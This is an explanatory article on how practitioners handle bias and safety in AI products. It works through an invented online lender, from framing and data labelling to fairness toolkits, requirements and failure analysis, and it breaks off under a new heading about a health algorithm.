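# How Software Engineers Handle Bias and Safety in AI Systems

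## How an AI product is built and where engineers affect bias and safety

An AI product is software in which at least one part learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Lenders use such software to decide who gets credit, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and advertisers to choose who sees a job posting. A growing number of products contain a large language model (LLM), which has learned from enormous amounts of text to write replies to requests. Any of these products can treat some groups worse than others or cause serious harm.

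Practitioners, the people who build, test, deploy and maintain AI products, have a large influence on bias and safety. They pick the data, write the tests, decide when a version is ready and respond when it fails. Companies use the term "responsible AI" for the part of this work that concerns fairness, safety, transparency, privacy and accountability. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners and describes responsible AI as a matter of everyday decisions, trade-offs and workflows as well as principles.

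An invented lender can show where those decisions fall. It offers personal loans online and wants a model that predicts which applicants will repay.

### What bias and safety mean

"Bias" has two meanings in this work. Statisticians use it to mean systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts this with random error, which balances out on average. Applicants and lawyers use "bias" to mean that one group fares worse than another. A model can have one kind of bias without the other. If the lender's model overstates everybody's risk of default by five percentage points, it has a systematic error but perhaps no gap between groups. If it predicts perfectly but women in that market earn less than men, it may approve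 far fewer women without making any statistical error.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this second case historical bias: the data describe the world correctly, and the world is the problem. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Whether the search results should show that share is a question about values, and better measurement cannot settle it. (Google chose to show more women.)

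US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Disparate impact means that a policy that appears neutral disproportionately harms a group sharing such an attribute. Schwartz and colleagues warn that an assessment can screen out one disabled job applicant even if disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else, so comparing group averages would miss the problem.

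ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, gives an older engineering definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values, so a safe product still carries some risk. The guide counts only damage to people's health, property or the environment as harm, so a wrongly refused loan is hardly a safety matter. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework now under revision, likewise lists "safe" and "fair, with harmful bias managed" as separate properties that influence each other. A product team needs a somewhat wider definition of safety, freedom from unacceptable harm, which also covers leaked bank details or ruinous financial advice.

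Researchers often mean something narrower by "AI safety". *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that sorts machine-learning papers by topic, reserves the term for work on highly capable systems and the dangers of misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and it places discrimination and privacy loss under AI ethics. The boundary depends partly on the study's own definitions, which put most work on social bias in LLMs under ethics. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, also found separate safety and ethics communities with only fragile links between them.

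The same team in a company usually has to deal with both bias and safety, and one fault can involve both. If software that transcribes what a patient tells a doctor drops a "not", it could reverse a diagnosis, which is a safety problem. If it drops more words for speakers with one accent, that is also a bias problem. One bad transcript is enough to reveal a hazard, but a lender has to compare decisions across many applicants to detect unequal outcomes. A fix for one problem can also worsen the other. A filter that blocks threatening messages makes a chat service safer, but it treats people unequally if it misreads one dialect as threatening.

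### The lender's model from first idea to monitoring

The work starts with framing, when the lender has to decide what "will repay" means, and every later stage depends on that decision. The model could predict whether a borrower will miss three payments in the first two years, or it could predict how much profit the loan will bring, which sounds closer to what the business wants. But a borrower who pays late every month and runs up fees can be very profitable, so a model trained to predict profit may steer loans towards people whom the debt is hurting. Schwartz and colleagues place this choice in a "pre-design" stage, together with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all, and stress that it matters who decides.

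Next the team gathers past loans and labels each one as repaid or not. The lender knows the outcome only for people it lent money to, so an engineer must decide what to do about the applicants it turned down. If the engineer leaves them out, the model has little data about people like them. Labelling them all as defaulters teaches the model to imitate the old loan officers, including their prejudices.

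Suresh and Guttag would call the first fault representation bias (too few examples of some of the people the model will later judge) and the second measurement bias (a label or input that is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest). They illustrate the difference with two imaginary colleagues. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates. Collecting more data on women does not help him, because his labels are ratings that people gave, and those ratings favour men. More data with the same flawed labels would not fix the problem, so more of the old officers' refusals would not help the lender either.

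Researchers have measured representation bias in real systems. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from Pakistan or India.

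During training, an engineer fits the model to the labelled examples and compares different versions. The engineer also decides whether to use a single model for everybody. A month without income is a warning sign for a salaried applicant but normal for a ski instructor in summer. If the data contain few seasonal workers, a single model may apply the salaried pattern to them and refuse people who pay reliably. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. A later version of their framework, summarised in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), adds learning bias, where a modelling choice itself widens the gap in performance between groups.

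The team then tests the model on examples held back from training, and someone has to choose which results to look at. Suppose the test set contains 9,000 long-settled residents and 1,000 recent immigrants, and the model is wrong about 5% of the first group and 20% of the second. That makes 450 + 200 = 650 errors in 10,000 cases, or 6.5% overall. If the release gate (the condition a new version must meet before it reaches users) requires only an overall error rate below 10%, the model passes, even though its error rate is four times as high for immigrants as for long-settled residents. Splitting the results by group takes little extra code, provided the lender knows who belongs to which group. Choosing the right formula for comparing the groups is harder and is part of measuring bias.

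The model outputs a probability of repayment, so before release someone must also choose the cut-off below which the lender refuses a loan. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000, the lender breaks even where 1,000*p* = 5,000(1 − *p*), or at a repayment probability *p* of about 0.83. With the cut-off set there, the lender refuses an applicant at 0.80. If the predictions are accurate, four out of five such applicants would have repaid, but the calculation leaves out the harm that refusal does to them. An engineer who copies the break-even point into the code has made a decision about fairness, perhaps without noticing. Staff can also introduce deployment bias, which means using a system in ways its builders did not plan for. This happens, for example, if loan officers set interest rates with a score that the team tested only for yes-or-no decisions.

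After release, the pool of applicants changes. Interest rates rise, or an advertising campaign brings in younger people, and the applicants no longer resemble those in the training data. Engineers call this drift, and they have to decide which numbers to monitor for it. Approval rates and the mix of applicants, tracked by group, give an earlier signal than the default rate, which arrives up to two years late and covers only people who got a loan. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of good applicants from one district can therefore have an excellent default rate. Those refusals also produce no repayment records, so the next model will have even less data about that district.

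*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the people involved in these decisions into six groups. Leaders set goals and policy. Designers, who include product managers and compliance experts, turn a business goal into a technical problem. Developers prepare data and train models, and deployers check the result and fit it into existing systems. End-users work with the output, and impacted communities live with its effects. At the lender, the end-user is the loan officer, while the applicant, who has most to lose, belongs to the last group and has no role in the project. In practice these roles overlap, and developers often help to frame the problem or approve the final model. Deng and colleagues also found that, since about 2023, more companies have created specialised posts such as responsible AI engineer or AI ethics specialist.

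### Building on another company's language model

Now suppose the lender adds an assistant that answers applicants' questions and helps them upload documents. The lender will almost certainly use another company's language model rather than train its own. It will send requests to that model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over a network.

The team then has no control over what the model learned from or how, and it cannot remove a stereotype that the model picked up in training. It does control everything around the model. It writes the prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request. It selects the documents that the system looks up and passes to the model, a technique known as retrieval. If those documents include an out-of-date fee schedule, the model will give confident wrong answers. The team also decides which tools the model may use. An assistant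 that can only read an application can do less damage than one that can also withdraw it. The team also chooses the tests and the guardrails, which are separate checks that block or change inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies build agents, LLM-based programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in use or on trial. Seventeen of the 20 teams relied on closed models, whose inner workings the supplier keeps private, and 14 did no further training. Teams made their agents reliable mostly by limiting what the agents could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and some of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access or let them act only in a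 sealed test environment. The data date from April to November 2025 and lean towards the researchers' professional contacts, so the exact shares may not hold today, although the division of control between supplier and customer probably does.

That division creates two difficulties the lender did not have with its repayment model. First, the supplier can replace the model. Prompts and tests tend to suit one version, and Pan and colleagues report that newer models sometimes broke working products, so teams had to keep the old version running alongside the new one. Second, faults are harder to locate. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who build on existing models. Many could collect evidence of bad answers but could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model had caused them. If the assistant gives vaguer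 answers to people who write in broken English, the lender may see the pattern and still not know what to change.

### Assurance

*Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether systems are trustworthy, safe, secure and working as intended. Assurance goes further than testing that only the engineers see, because it also gives other people grounds to rely on the system.

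An assurance claim needs to state the use it covers. "The model is fair" is too vague to check. Evidence could support or refute a more specific claim, such as that, for personal loans under $10,000, the model wrongly refuses reliable applicants at rates that differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women. That evidence would have to account for the fact that the lender doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid. The claim would not apply to mortgages, and it would need new evidence after the model is retrained.

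The developer, the company that deploys the system, or an outside firm can do this work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) favours a bigger role for outside firms because they can verify claims independently, but acknowledges that the quality of what they sell is unclear and that some assurance tools on the market do not reduce risk.

### Research aims and product aims

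Many methods that practitioners might use come from research papers, and researchers have different aims from product teams. Researchers who propose a way to reduce bias want it to work in general. They usually test it on a public dataset that other researchers have used and report an improvement on a chosen metric. Keeping the dataset fixed is sensible because it lets researchers compare methods.

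The lender needs a system that works for one product, on data that change every month, by a date its sales team has already promised a partner. It wants few defaults, quick answers, reasons it can give to refused applicants, small gaps between groups, and low running costs. Measurement can show how far two of these goals conflict, but as NIST points out, it cannot determine how to resolve the conflict, and people have to set the thresholds. A rule that suits one product can be wrong for another. Suresh and Guttag note that making predictions independent of sex may make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where sex can matter for interpreting a patient's symptoms.

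Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish model-level evaluation, which measures a language model's abilities on standard tasks, from product-level evaluation, which covers the whole system, including its interface and users. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. The five teams that built a benchmark found it hard to reuse elsewhere. Most teams also chose not to train the model further, despite the strong results of such training in research, partly because they would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier changed versions. That is a reasonable choice for a product team, but readers could not tell this from a paper that reports only the gain on a fixed benchmark.

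Methods for handling bias and safety therefore have to be usable by practitioners. Even a method with good published results protects no one if engineers don't apply it. No researcher is present when the lender's engineer decides how to label refused applicants or copies a cut-off into the code. The engineer may also know things that no general method includes, such as that one branch used to turn away seasonal workers out of habit.

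The available tools do not match the stages where these decisions are made. Kuehnert and colleagues collected 226 responsible AI tools and found evidence for only 36.3% that the makers had checked either usability (whether practitioners can easily apply the tool) or effectiveness (whether applying it brings the promised benefit). That figure is generous, because a hypothetical case study was enough to count as a check. Of the tools with such evidence, 59.8% addressed statistical modelling, 26.8% monitoring and 17.1% the initial question of whether the product is worth building. They warn that unchecked tools can create false assurance. For example, a team might run such a tool, see no alarm and release the model.

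## Why research methods often do not fit engineering work

By 2019, researchers had written many algorithms for removing bias from a model, but the people building products often wanted other kinds of help. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then anonymously surveyed 267. In the longer interviews, they asked people to recall a fairness problem and imagine they could have asked an oracle any question at the time.

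Most research on fairness took the training data as fixed and adjusted the model, but engineering teams usually tried to improve the data first. About a fifth of the survey respondents had worked on a team that tried to fix a fairness problem, and 73% of those said the team had collected more training data, the most common remedy. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring wanted to know which schools to collect essays from, which this research did not address. To score African American students fairly, the model needed examples of such students doing well, but these were rare in the data, and the company had to pay people to score every essay it looked at. Teams also had little idea how much data they needed. One developer complained of waiting two weeks to find out whether a new batch had been enough.

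Teams also wanted help finding problems. About half the respondents said that, despite user studies, their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. One engineer expected to hear about unfairness when "someone raises hell online". Another developer knew that an image captioner kept misidentifying celebrities from some countries but could not easily correct it because nobody on the team knew what, for example, the Taiwanese celebrities looked like.

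Some fixes did not involve the model. When a captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional".

Holstein and colleagues recruited through contacts and sought out teams whose products had received bad press. Their interviewees therefore probably cared more about fairness than most practitioners, yet they still ran into these obstacles.

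### What has changed since 2019

The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues gives the fullest account of the years that followed, covering 161 peer-reviewed studies published by August 2025. In the early studies, many developers did not see fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it usually did so on their own initiative or after a public incident. From 2023 on, more practitioners described established test procedures, and some developers said fairness testing had become a habit.

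Engineers had also begun to use fairness toolkits, which are software libraries that compute fairness metrics (formulas that compare a model's decisions or errors between groups) and often offer ways to reduce the gaps. The best known are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Before 2022, many interviewees had never heard of such tools. In later studies, interviewees were using them to audit products and adapting them to their own systems.

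Comparing interviews from different years can mislead, because a researcher in 2024 could recruit specialists who hardly existed in 2019. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. However, when Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues surveyed 117 professionals for *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (2023), the respondents still ranked fairness below qualities such as accuracy and security.

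The fit between the tools and the work has improved much less. More than 100 of the 161 papers report that tools and guidance are too abstract, or not adapted to the product, industry or stage of development. Only 19 of the 161 propose something for a particular application, industry or stage. A 2024 survey of over 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not match particular stages of development. More than 120 papers report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, lack the knowledge or training for it. A similar number report that companies give the work low priority, which is more a management problem than a problem with the tools.

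These counts show that the complaint is persistent, but not what share of practitioners would make it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. An interviewee's complaint that a checklist is too vague doesn't establish that a more specific one would have led to a fairer product. The participants were mostly Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. (The review is inconsistent about how many included Americans, giving 130 of 161 in one place and 38% in another.) Most of the studies concern prediction models, so the evidence on products built with generative AI is thin. The reviewers are also insiders, since five of the nine are at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn started, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

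### How practitioners use the toolkits

Interviews rely on what people remember and choose to tell. Before he led the review, Wesley Deng watched practitioners try the tools in a study with Nagireddy and other colleagues, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Participants first built a model to help teachers decide which pupils needed extra tutoring, using records of about 650 pupils in Portuguese secondary schools. In an hour-long session, they then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and tried to apply one of them while thinking aloud. Eleven people finished the study. All had met fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. The researchers also ran a survey, in which 56 practitioners completed at least one section.

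Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine dealt with it by removing or ignoring it. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". It can fail because other columns carry much of the same information. If the lender deletes sex but keeps occupation and working hours, its model can still learn to treat women differently. None of the seven considered whether other features might act as stand-ins. If the team deletes the column without keeping a copy, it also can no longer measure the gap.

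Some participants changed the problem to suit the tool. Seven had started by predicting a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to sorting cases into categories after seeing that both toolkits supported this better. The change matters to pupils because a school can use predicted grades to rank them by need, whereas a yes-or-no label puts a pupil just below the line in the same group as one who is failing everything. Only two participants objected to redefining the problem to fit the toolkit.

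Most of the eleven participants copied code from the toolkit's examples. Only one tried to reason through what a metric or choice of sensitive feature would imply. An hour-long session with an unfamiliar tool encourages such shortcuts, and the sample is too small to estimate how common they are. But participants said they would do the same at work, and 14 of the 24 survey respondents who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution.

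Public code gives a less artificial view of engineering work, but the name of a fairness toolkit in a product's code is weak evidence that anyone has checked for bias. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that used any of 13 such toolkits. They found 1,885 candidates and kept 204, discarding, for example, projects that mentioned a toolkit only in a comment or loaded it but never called it. Some of the remaining 204 are also doubtful. One used a toolkit only for a helper function that converts a file of comments and has no bearing on fairness.

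The same researchers analysed 4,212 posts and comments in which people reported trouble with the toolkits. Users wrote about bugs and failed installations. They also asked which method to follow, were unsure what fairness meant in their own setting, and did not know how to check the result after trying to reduce a gap. Many of the public projects are learning exercises, and companies keep most of their code private, so the study cannot show how often commercial teams use toolkits.

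Practitioners misread other tools too. Interpretability tools produce charts and scores meant to show why a model made a prediction. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which the 2026 review describes, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. At the lender, an engineer might see that postcode strongly influences decisions and decide that it simply reflects income. The chart shows only that the model relies on postcode, so the link to income is the engineer's assumption.

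Research methods can fit engineering work. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten practitioners tried a new interpretability tool. Most used it successfully to answer questions about a model, although they struggled with some of the underlying concepts. The researchers concluded that any such tool should include a well-designed tutorial, even for experienced users.

### Why the tools fit badly

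The lender has to supply a table with one row per applicant to check its repayment model with a toolkit. A typical check needs the model's decision, whether the applicant repaid, and the group the applicant belongs to. Public research datasets usually include all of this, but a product team often cannot fill in the group column.

Holstein and colleagues found that many teams had demographic data only for whole regions or organisations, if they had any. School policies and privacy law typically prevent American companies from collecting such data about individual pupils. One interviewee pointed out that knowing a school's demographics helps little if only its gifted or remedial pupils use the product.

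Some teams tried to guess which demographic groups people belonged to. One that worked on automated hiring built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided against using it. Wrong guesses can hide part of a real gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size, and its tool puts a random 20% of each group in the wrong one. The first group's approval rate then appears to be 66%, because a fifth of the people counted in it belong to the second group. The second group's rate appears to be 54%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. If the tool makes more mistakes for one group, or for people the lender refused, the distortion is harder to predict.

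Even with a complete table, engineers still have to choose a metric, and AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, practitioners who wanted to use toolkits often did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. The disparate impact metric compares approval rates across all applicants, while equal opportunity compares them only among people who would repay. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay. A model that predicts perfectly approves exactly those people, so it satisfies equal opportunity. It does poorly on disparate impact, because women's approval rate is three-quarters of men's. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to refuse 20 men who would repay, approve 20 women who would default, or do some of each. A toolkit can calculate both metrics correctly, but somebody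 at the lender has to decide which gap matters for personal loans.

Practitioners who do not know which metrics to choose may compute all of them. According to the review, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, found that many practitioners applied every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. With dozens of metrics that can disagree even about a perfect model, a team that chooses after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that makes the model look good, and no common practice prevents this. Balayn and Gadiraju (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, interviewed 30 developers and found no standard in what concerned them or how they dealt with harm.

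Generated text fits the table even less well. When the lender's chat assistant answers a question about fees, many different replies would be acceptable, so there may be no single right answer to compare its reply with. The assistant may also have no information about who is asking. A reply can also do harm through its tone or what it leaves out. An engineer could have a second model label each reply "helpful" or "unhelpful" and feed those labels to the toolkit, but the result would depend on whether the second model labels all groups' conversations equally well.

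In 2019, practitioners who built chatbots and search engines were already complaining that they had looked through the research for metrics and often found none that suited their products. Many of the metrics dealt with how loans, jobs and other limited goods are allocated, while these teams worried about stereotypes and demeaning associations. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners still struggle to define a fair output for generative systems. Practitioners also want to evaluate whole conversations, but standard toolkits mostly cannot do this because they were designed for classifiers.

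The last difficulty is fitting the tool into engineers' existing work. Ten of the eleven participants in the think-aloud study said a toolkit would have to fit their current workflow before their workplace could adopt it. Eight said that Fairlearn's commands closely resemble those of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library many of them used routinely. This similarity saves engineers from learning a new way of working, but it doesn't help with stages the toolkit leaves out. Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies said that toolkits concentrate on a model's predictions and offer little for exploring data or managing the people who label it.

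Das and colleagues' study of public code seems to contradict them, since 66% of projects applied a fairness toolkit just after the data-labelling stage. But the toolkits' methods for that stage reweight, transform or relabel data that has already been collected, so the essay-scoring engineer would still not know which schools to approach.

Professional testers have a similar problem. *From Literature to Practice* (2024) reviewed fairness testing tools and found none made to help testers design and run fairness test cases. The results must also make sense to people who do not write code. Six participants in the think-aloud study liked a Fairlearn dashboard that showed gaps as charts, and some thought it would help them convince managers. Fairlearn's developers have since stopped working on the dashboard.

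Teams can partly fix this mismatch themselves. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners might adapt a general fairness checklist. Makers design such resources to apply to many products, which can leave them too general to use. Data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into tools they already had. This takes time, which managers may not grant.

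### Tools that nobody maintains

Even a fairness toolkit that suits the work may not install, because it relies on other libraries and somebody has to update it when they change. *Bita* (2025), a paper on a conversational assistant for fairness testing, lists broken dependencies, sparse documentation and the assumption that users are machine learning experts among the common faults of existing tools.

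In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined about 60 fairness tools on GitHub. They classed 32.2% as active, meaning at least one change in the previous six months, 62.7% as inactive, and 5.1% as archived, meaning the owner had closed the project to changes. More than half of the projects had become inactive within their first three years. The researchers sorted the projects with a classifier they had trained on 1,003 others, so some labels may be wrong. A small tool can also work well without frequent changes.

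For an engineer, the choice of tool matters more than the overall share. Projects backed by companies or other non-academic organisations were maintained most regularly, and Fairlearn received steady contributions every year. Most tools from universities and individuals had only occasional activity. A researcher may have little reason to maintain code after publishing the paper about it, whereas a product team may need the same check to run for years. It can also be hard to tell which tools are still maintained. The 2024 review of testing tools praises Scikit-fairness for its documentation and regular updates, but Das and colleagues left it out of their study because, according to its page, it had been renamed Fairlearn.

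New tools appear as products change. Contributions to LangTest, which tests language models, rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, as did interest in Giskard, another recent project. Some developers are evidently trying to provide what classifier toolkits lack.

### The case for toolkits

In the recent studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners praised the toolkits, despite their faults, for making it easier to start, because a team no longer has to write every metric from scratch. If the lender already has the table, an engineer who might never have started without a toolkit can use one to compare error rates by group in an afternoon.

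People can also learn about fairness from toolkits. In the 2022 survey, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore one to learn about fairness concepts. One participant in the think-aloud study, whose company offered few materials on the subject, valued the reading list in AI Fairness 360. Only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, so a toolkit's documentation may be the closest thing to training that some people get.

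The toolkits are not to blame for every mistake people make when using them. The participants who removed sex from the data were following an idea they already had, and a good tutorial might have corrected it. The five who recast their problem are better evidence against the tools, since they did so because of what the toolkits supported. Interviews cannot settle whether the gain in awareness outweighs such errors, because that depends on what happens to the products.

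Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues think toolkits should stay quick to start using but interrupt people who are about to make a common mistake. For instance, if the lender's engineer deletes the column for sex, the toolkit could warn that other columns may still reveal a person's sex.

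## Setting requirements and looking for hazards before building

Before the team builds anything, someone has to decide what the lender owes its applicants, because a toolkit can't, and write it down as requirements that the team can later test.

"Be fair" is not an adequate requirement, and longer versions can be just as bad. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". They object that developers would not know how to measure this. Read literally, the requirement would also prevent the lender from considering income or debts, which is a worse fault.

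To repair it, the team first has to say who could be harmed and by which error. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid harms that applicant, while approving one who cannot repay may leave them in debt for years. A limit on the first error does not limit the second. The team then needs a numerical limit, and the lender's assurance claim about wrongful refusals already contains one, a gap of at most two percentage points between men and women. This becomes a requirement if every new version has to meet it before release.

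If 10,000 women who would repay apply each year, a two-point gap could mean about 200 more refusals than they would get at the men's rate. A statistician can calculate that number but has no special authority to accept it. The head of lending should sign off on it, preferably after hearing from someone who can speak for applicants. The requirement should also state what happens when a version fails to meet it.

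Safety requirements more often limit how frequently something goes wrong, and the tolerable rate depends on the harm. The lender might accept that its chat assistant misstates a branch's opening hours once in 200 answers but a fee only once in 5,000. Checking the fee limit takes a lot of testing. If 1,000 test conversations contain no wrong fee, the true rate could still plausibly be 3 in 1,000, and the team would need about 15,000 conversations without a wrong fee to support a claim of 1 in 5,000. Some harms must never happen, and no amount of testing can prove that they won't. If the assistant must never withdraw an application by mistake, the engineer should write code that blocks the withdrawal until the applicant presses a button.

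### What teams do now

Few teams write requirements like these. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about AI projects in 23 countries. Their recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so their sample should contain fewer fairness enthusiasts than those of earlier studies such as Holstein's. Some participants needed the term "fairness" explained. One thought that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%.

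Ten of the 26 said their organisations did not officially document fairness requirements, and some of them relied on what people said in meetings. Only three used explicit fairness metrics, while eleven used ordinary performance measures such as accuracy instead. Sixteen left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against each other. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Four put fairness first, and some of them would extend a deadline for it.

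A data science manager said that fairness lost out unless someone had framed it as a product requirement. Another participant said that his team had no fairness requirement and so faced no trade-off. A team facing a deadline may still drop a written requirement, but someone then has to decide to drop it.

The sample is small and includes many people with research titles. The interviewers also gave a definition and examples of fairness to participants unfamiliar with it, which may have shaped their later answers. Still, *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same gap, based on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners. Organisations had ethical guidelines but seldom turned them into steps for the people writing the software.

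When teams did set a fairness requirement, they usually started from the data. Ten participants described noticing an imbalance or a sensitive column and then requiring that it be addressed. Only two described starting from what stakeholders or experts said. A team that starts from its data can find problems in the columns it has, but it may never ask whether it is predicting the right thing. Teams can also start from hazard analysis, a structured search before release for ways a system could cause harm.

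### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on projects such as the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues describe the method's steps and ask whether it could work for machine learning.

The lender's team would start by listing what each part of the system has to do: read the uploaded documents, estimate income, predict repayment, explain a refusal. For each function, the team writes down how it could go wrong, along with the failure's effect, its possible causes and how anyone would notice it. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers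 first. Rismani and colleagues print the detection scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected, which would give higher priority to the failures that are easiest to notice.

Here are three entries, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model treats a seasonal worker's off-season as lost income and refuses a reliable applicant | 6 | 5 | 9 | 270 |
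| Model approves a loan that the borrower cannot afford | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
| Upload page rejects a valid payslip | 3 | 6 | 1 | 18 |

The first failure gets a 9 for detection because refused applicants leave no repayment record. The team might calculate income over twelve months and lend to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off to see whether they repay. If these changes lower occurrence to 2 and detection to 4, the product falls to 48.

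The arithmetic looks more exact than it is. The scores are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose an occurrence score of 3 stands for one application in 10,000 and a 6 for one in 100. The second failure is a hundred times as common, but its higher score only doubles the product. Very different failures can also get the same product. A failure that ruins a borrower but is rare and fairly easy to spot gets 60 (10 × 2 × 3), and so does a recurring nuisance (3 × 5 × 4).

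Even the order of the list can depend on how the severity scale is numbered. Suppose two failures are equally hard to detect, so their ranking depends only on severity times occurrence. One has severity 9 and occurrence 3, which makes 27. The other has severity 5 and occurrence 6, which makes 30, so it ranks higher. If the scale had labelled the second failure's harm 4 instead of 5, its product would be 24 and it would rank lower, although neither failure had changed. A team can still use the products as a rough guide, but it should look at every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

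The severity score also depends on whose harm is counted. Some of the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed asked how far they should protect the company's interests as opposed to those of users or society. A wrongly refused loan costs the lender $1,000 in lost profit, which might be a severity of 2. For an applicant who needs a car to get to work, it might be an 8. If the other two scores stay the same, the product is 90 for the lender and 360 for the applicant.

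### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA examines a system part by part, so it is good at finding parts that break. But people can be harmed even when every part does what its designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method that engineers have used in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space programme, addresses such cases. It doesn't use probabilities or scores.

The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as a reliable applicant going without credit or a borrower sinking into debt. It then draws a control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the process and what information they get back. At the lender, a credit manager sets the cut-off, the model applies it, and a loan officer can override a refusal. The manager gets a monthly default rate, and the officer sees the model's score. Refused applicants can complain to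 a call centre, but the diagram shows no line from the call centre to the manager.

Then the team takes each control action and considers four ways it could be unsafe. For the officer's override, they might be these:

- The officer does not override the refusal of a reliable seasonal worker.
- The officer overrides a refusal that was right, and the borrower cannot repay.
- The override comes after the applicant has already taken an expensive loan elsewhere.
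- The lender ends its trial of manual reviews in spring, before the first off-season.

Last, the team works out how each of these could happen. In the first case, the officer handles 60 files a day, sees a score without the income history behind it, and earns a bonus for speed. The manager sees an excellent default rate and has no reason to intervene. No part of the system has broken, and retraining the model is only one of several possible remedies. The team could set a testable requirement, such as showing officers twelve months of income or sending the manager a monthly count of complaints.

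The method depends on a good diagram, and teams may struggle to draw one. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

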